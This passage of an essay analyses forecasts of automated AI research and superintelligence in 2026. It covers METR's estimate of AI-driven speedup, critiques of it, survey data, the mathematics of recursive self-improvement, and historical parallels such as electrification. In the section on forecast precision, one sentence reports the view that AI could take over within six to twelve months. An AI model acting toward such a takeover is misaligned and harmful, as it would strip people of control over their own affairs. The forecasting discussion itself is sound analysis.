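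By April 2026 the dates were moving closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on the length of software tasks that AI can finish, which Kokotajlo now thought was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his requirement for replacing programmers, from AI completing tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. That reduction saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new pace, so a substantial part of the change came from one judgement about what task length to require. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this was a huge weakness, since it is unclear whether any task length is the right one.

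The sharpest change in forecasts followed METR's November report on Anthropic, which estimated that AI was advancing about twice as fast there as before. METR guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI's help had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

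The forecasters used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. If AI's judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving at its recent rate, it will surpass that of the best researchers in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them gives mid-2028. Among the runs of the forecasters' computer model that matched METR's finding, the median date was February 2027. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all of it depends on data from one company, and a single error in that data could affect most of the results.

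### The case against 2027

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they appeared, but changed his mind within about two weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he doubts that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. In a model he uses, doubling the computing power for experiments speeds up progress 1.24-fold, even if AI helps no more than before.

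He also distrusts what employees report about themselves. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about this trade-off, the median answer was 40% of staff, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

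Even METR's headline estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind recently caught up with its rivals, although AI does not seem to have accelerated its research as much as theirs.

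His most important objection is that METR studied only how fast AI is getting better at AI research. Superintelligence also requires excellence in fields where data are scarce and success is hard to check, and METR's report gives no evidence about whether AI will stall there. He is right, and the objection matters more for the forecast of AI that surpasses experts everywhere than for the forecast of automated AI research. But automated researchers might find better ways to learn from scarce data, and nobody has yet been able to test this.

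### How precise the forecasts are

Other forecasters also brought their dates forward in November. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, one of the changes that prompted *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano's view is hard to reconcile with his 2018 forecast that the world economy would first double over four years, since the economy is still growing at about 3% a year.

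The latest large survey with published dates for human-level AI is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than the 2060 given in a similar survey the year before. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the researchers gave a 50% date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Many respondents evidently had no settled view, and the wording of the question affected their answers.

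Forecasters who expect to give a later date next year should give it now, so an unbiased forecaster's revisions should go in both directions. Kokotajlo's did, moving later and then earlier. Good's dates kept moving later, as the dates for fusion power have, which is a sign of bias.

Between August and November 2026, his date for automated AI research moved by about a year, mostly because of one report. A date that can move that far in three months is not accurate to within a year, and the forecasters don't claim that it is. In January, Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and did not reach 90% until 2195. News stories usually report only the middle of such a range.

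The November revision may still be too confident. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by the time of METR's report. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report such a figure if it was true as if it was false. The chance that it is true should then rise from 4% to about 29%, which is still far from certain. Lifland and colleagues discuss why the model might have been wrong, but if it was, its forecast of February 2027 also deserves little weight.

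Automated AI research could arrive in 2027 or well into the 2030s, and the evidence of 2026 seems to make the early dates much more plausible than they were. AI companies' own staff take those dates seriously. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The statement is unlikely to be mere advertising, because it asks governments to develop ways to slow the technology down.

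### Recursive improvement

Most forecasts of superintelligence soon after AGI depend on recursive improvement, which Good described in 1959. Once a machine is capable enough, people can have it design a better one, which designs a better one still, and progress accelerates sharply.

Whether it does depends on how quickly the research gets harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the research needed for a given rate of growth doubled every 13 years.

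These findings can be set against the growth in AI's own labour. Suppose AI does all the research, and that each doubling of its efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Suppose too that each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before. Then each doubling takes *k*/2 times as long. If the first takes a year, the next few go like this:

| *k* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
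|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 12 months | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 41 |

If *k* is below 2, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it, but if *k* is above 2, progress slows down even though the researchers keep improving. Sceptics who argue that ideas are getting harder to find therefore also have to show that this difficulty is growing faster than AI's ability to find ideas.

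Bloom and colleagues' own cases fall on opposite sides of the line. Chips doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each doubling took

18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15

times as much research as the one before. If chips had designed themselves, that would have been easy enough for an explosion. For the economy as a whole, productivity growing at 1.5% a year takes about 46 years to double, and over that time the research requirement grows about twelvefold, far above 2.

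Nobody knows *k* for AI research. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, which suggests that *k* is not yet high. But the company was also adding chips at the time, and the table accounts only for AI's labour. If researchers need more computing power to test each new idea, automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results.

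### Tools that make better tools

People have long used tools to make better tools. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson bored a cylinder for James Watt's steam engine that was accurate to about the thickness of a shilling. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut accurate screws, which made it possible to build more accurate lathes. By the 1850s Joseph Whitworth could measure to a millionth of an inch. This recursive improvement helped to transform industry, but it took about 80 years.

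Chip design is a closer parallel. In 1971, Intel's engineers drew the circuits of their first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors, by hand. The largest chips now have more than 100 billion, and no one could lay them out without software that runs on earlier chips. Yet this loop never made chips improve faster and faster. Even with better design software and 18 times as many researchers, the industry only kept transistor counts doubling about every two years.

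In both cases the tools sped up some of the work and people still did the rest. If tools make a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI does 80% of research ten times as fast. The whole then goes only about 3.6 times as fast, and it can never exceed five times, however quick the AI becomes, because people still do the remaining 20% at their old speed. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold.

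Machine tools and design software are therefore good precedents for AI research today, while people still choose many of the problems and judge the results. They suggest that AI may help a great deal to sustain progress without making it accelerate explosively. They are little help in predicting what happens if people are no longer needed at any step, because no earlier tool got that far. The nearest thing to a precedent is human research itself, in which a growing population found better ways to feed and educate more researchers. World economic growth did accelerate under those conditions, from far below 1% a year before 1700 to several per cent in the twentieth century. But that took centuries, and growth stopped accelerating once richer people began to have fewer children.

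### One moment or several

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* describes three routes to superintelligence besides recursive improvement, and they would move at different speeds. Scaling up existing systems can go no faster than companies can add computing power. A paradigm shift could come at any time. Large collectives of AI agents could follow soon after AGI, since copying a trained model takes minutes, whereas training a human expert takes decades. But a large group of people with median ability cannot necessarily do the work of a great scientist, so it is unclear how much copying alone would achieve.

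The report tentatively suggests that AGI would bring a series of large changes. This fits the history of flight, in which the first hop, the first useful aeroplane and the first Atlantic crossing were years apart. It also fits AI so far, where superhuman mathematics arrived well before reliable office work. But the routes could reinforce each other. If a collective of agents found the next paradigm within months, later generations might remember the series as a single event.

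### When an invention takes effect

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case that AI will change the world slowly. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them, and each stage has its own speed limit. Hospitals and banks cannot safely adopt a system just because it scores well on a test, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades.

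Electricity is their main example. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors drove only about 5% of the machinery in American factories. At first most owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts, which saved little. The main gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, but this often meant building a new factory and retraining managers. Productivity did not surge until the 1920s, forty years after the power station opened.

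On this view, a forecast of AGI needs two dates, one for the invention and one for its effects, and people who cite AI's test results are talking only about the invention. This explains 2026 rather well, since AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis but has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. In spring 2026, the median forecasts of economists, employees of AI companies and members of the public all put American growth in 2030 at only about 2.5% a year, although all three groups expected AI to advance substantially.

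The usual reply is that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, because it arrives over an internet connection that most workplaces already have. By Todd's figures, workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, while most forecasters had expected 4%. Electric motors took 17 years to reach a similar share of factory power, though the two measures are only loosely comparable. AI revenue has also grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario predicted annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

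Revenue and use show that companies are adopting AI, but not that they have reorganised around it. Factory owners bought many electric motors before they learned how to arrange them. Unlike a motor, though, AI might do part of the reorganising itself, because an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, or use programs that people already use. AI companies are the first real test of this, because they have rebuilt much of their own research around AI within about two years. Even at these companies, estimates of how much faster AI makes people range from 1.3 times to 12 times.

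AI companies are also the easiest case, because their staff understand the tools, much of their work is code that a computer can test, and they can try a program without having it licensed first. Elsewhere, people still do much of the adapting. Basil Halperin, for example, had to supervise the transfer of his playlists.
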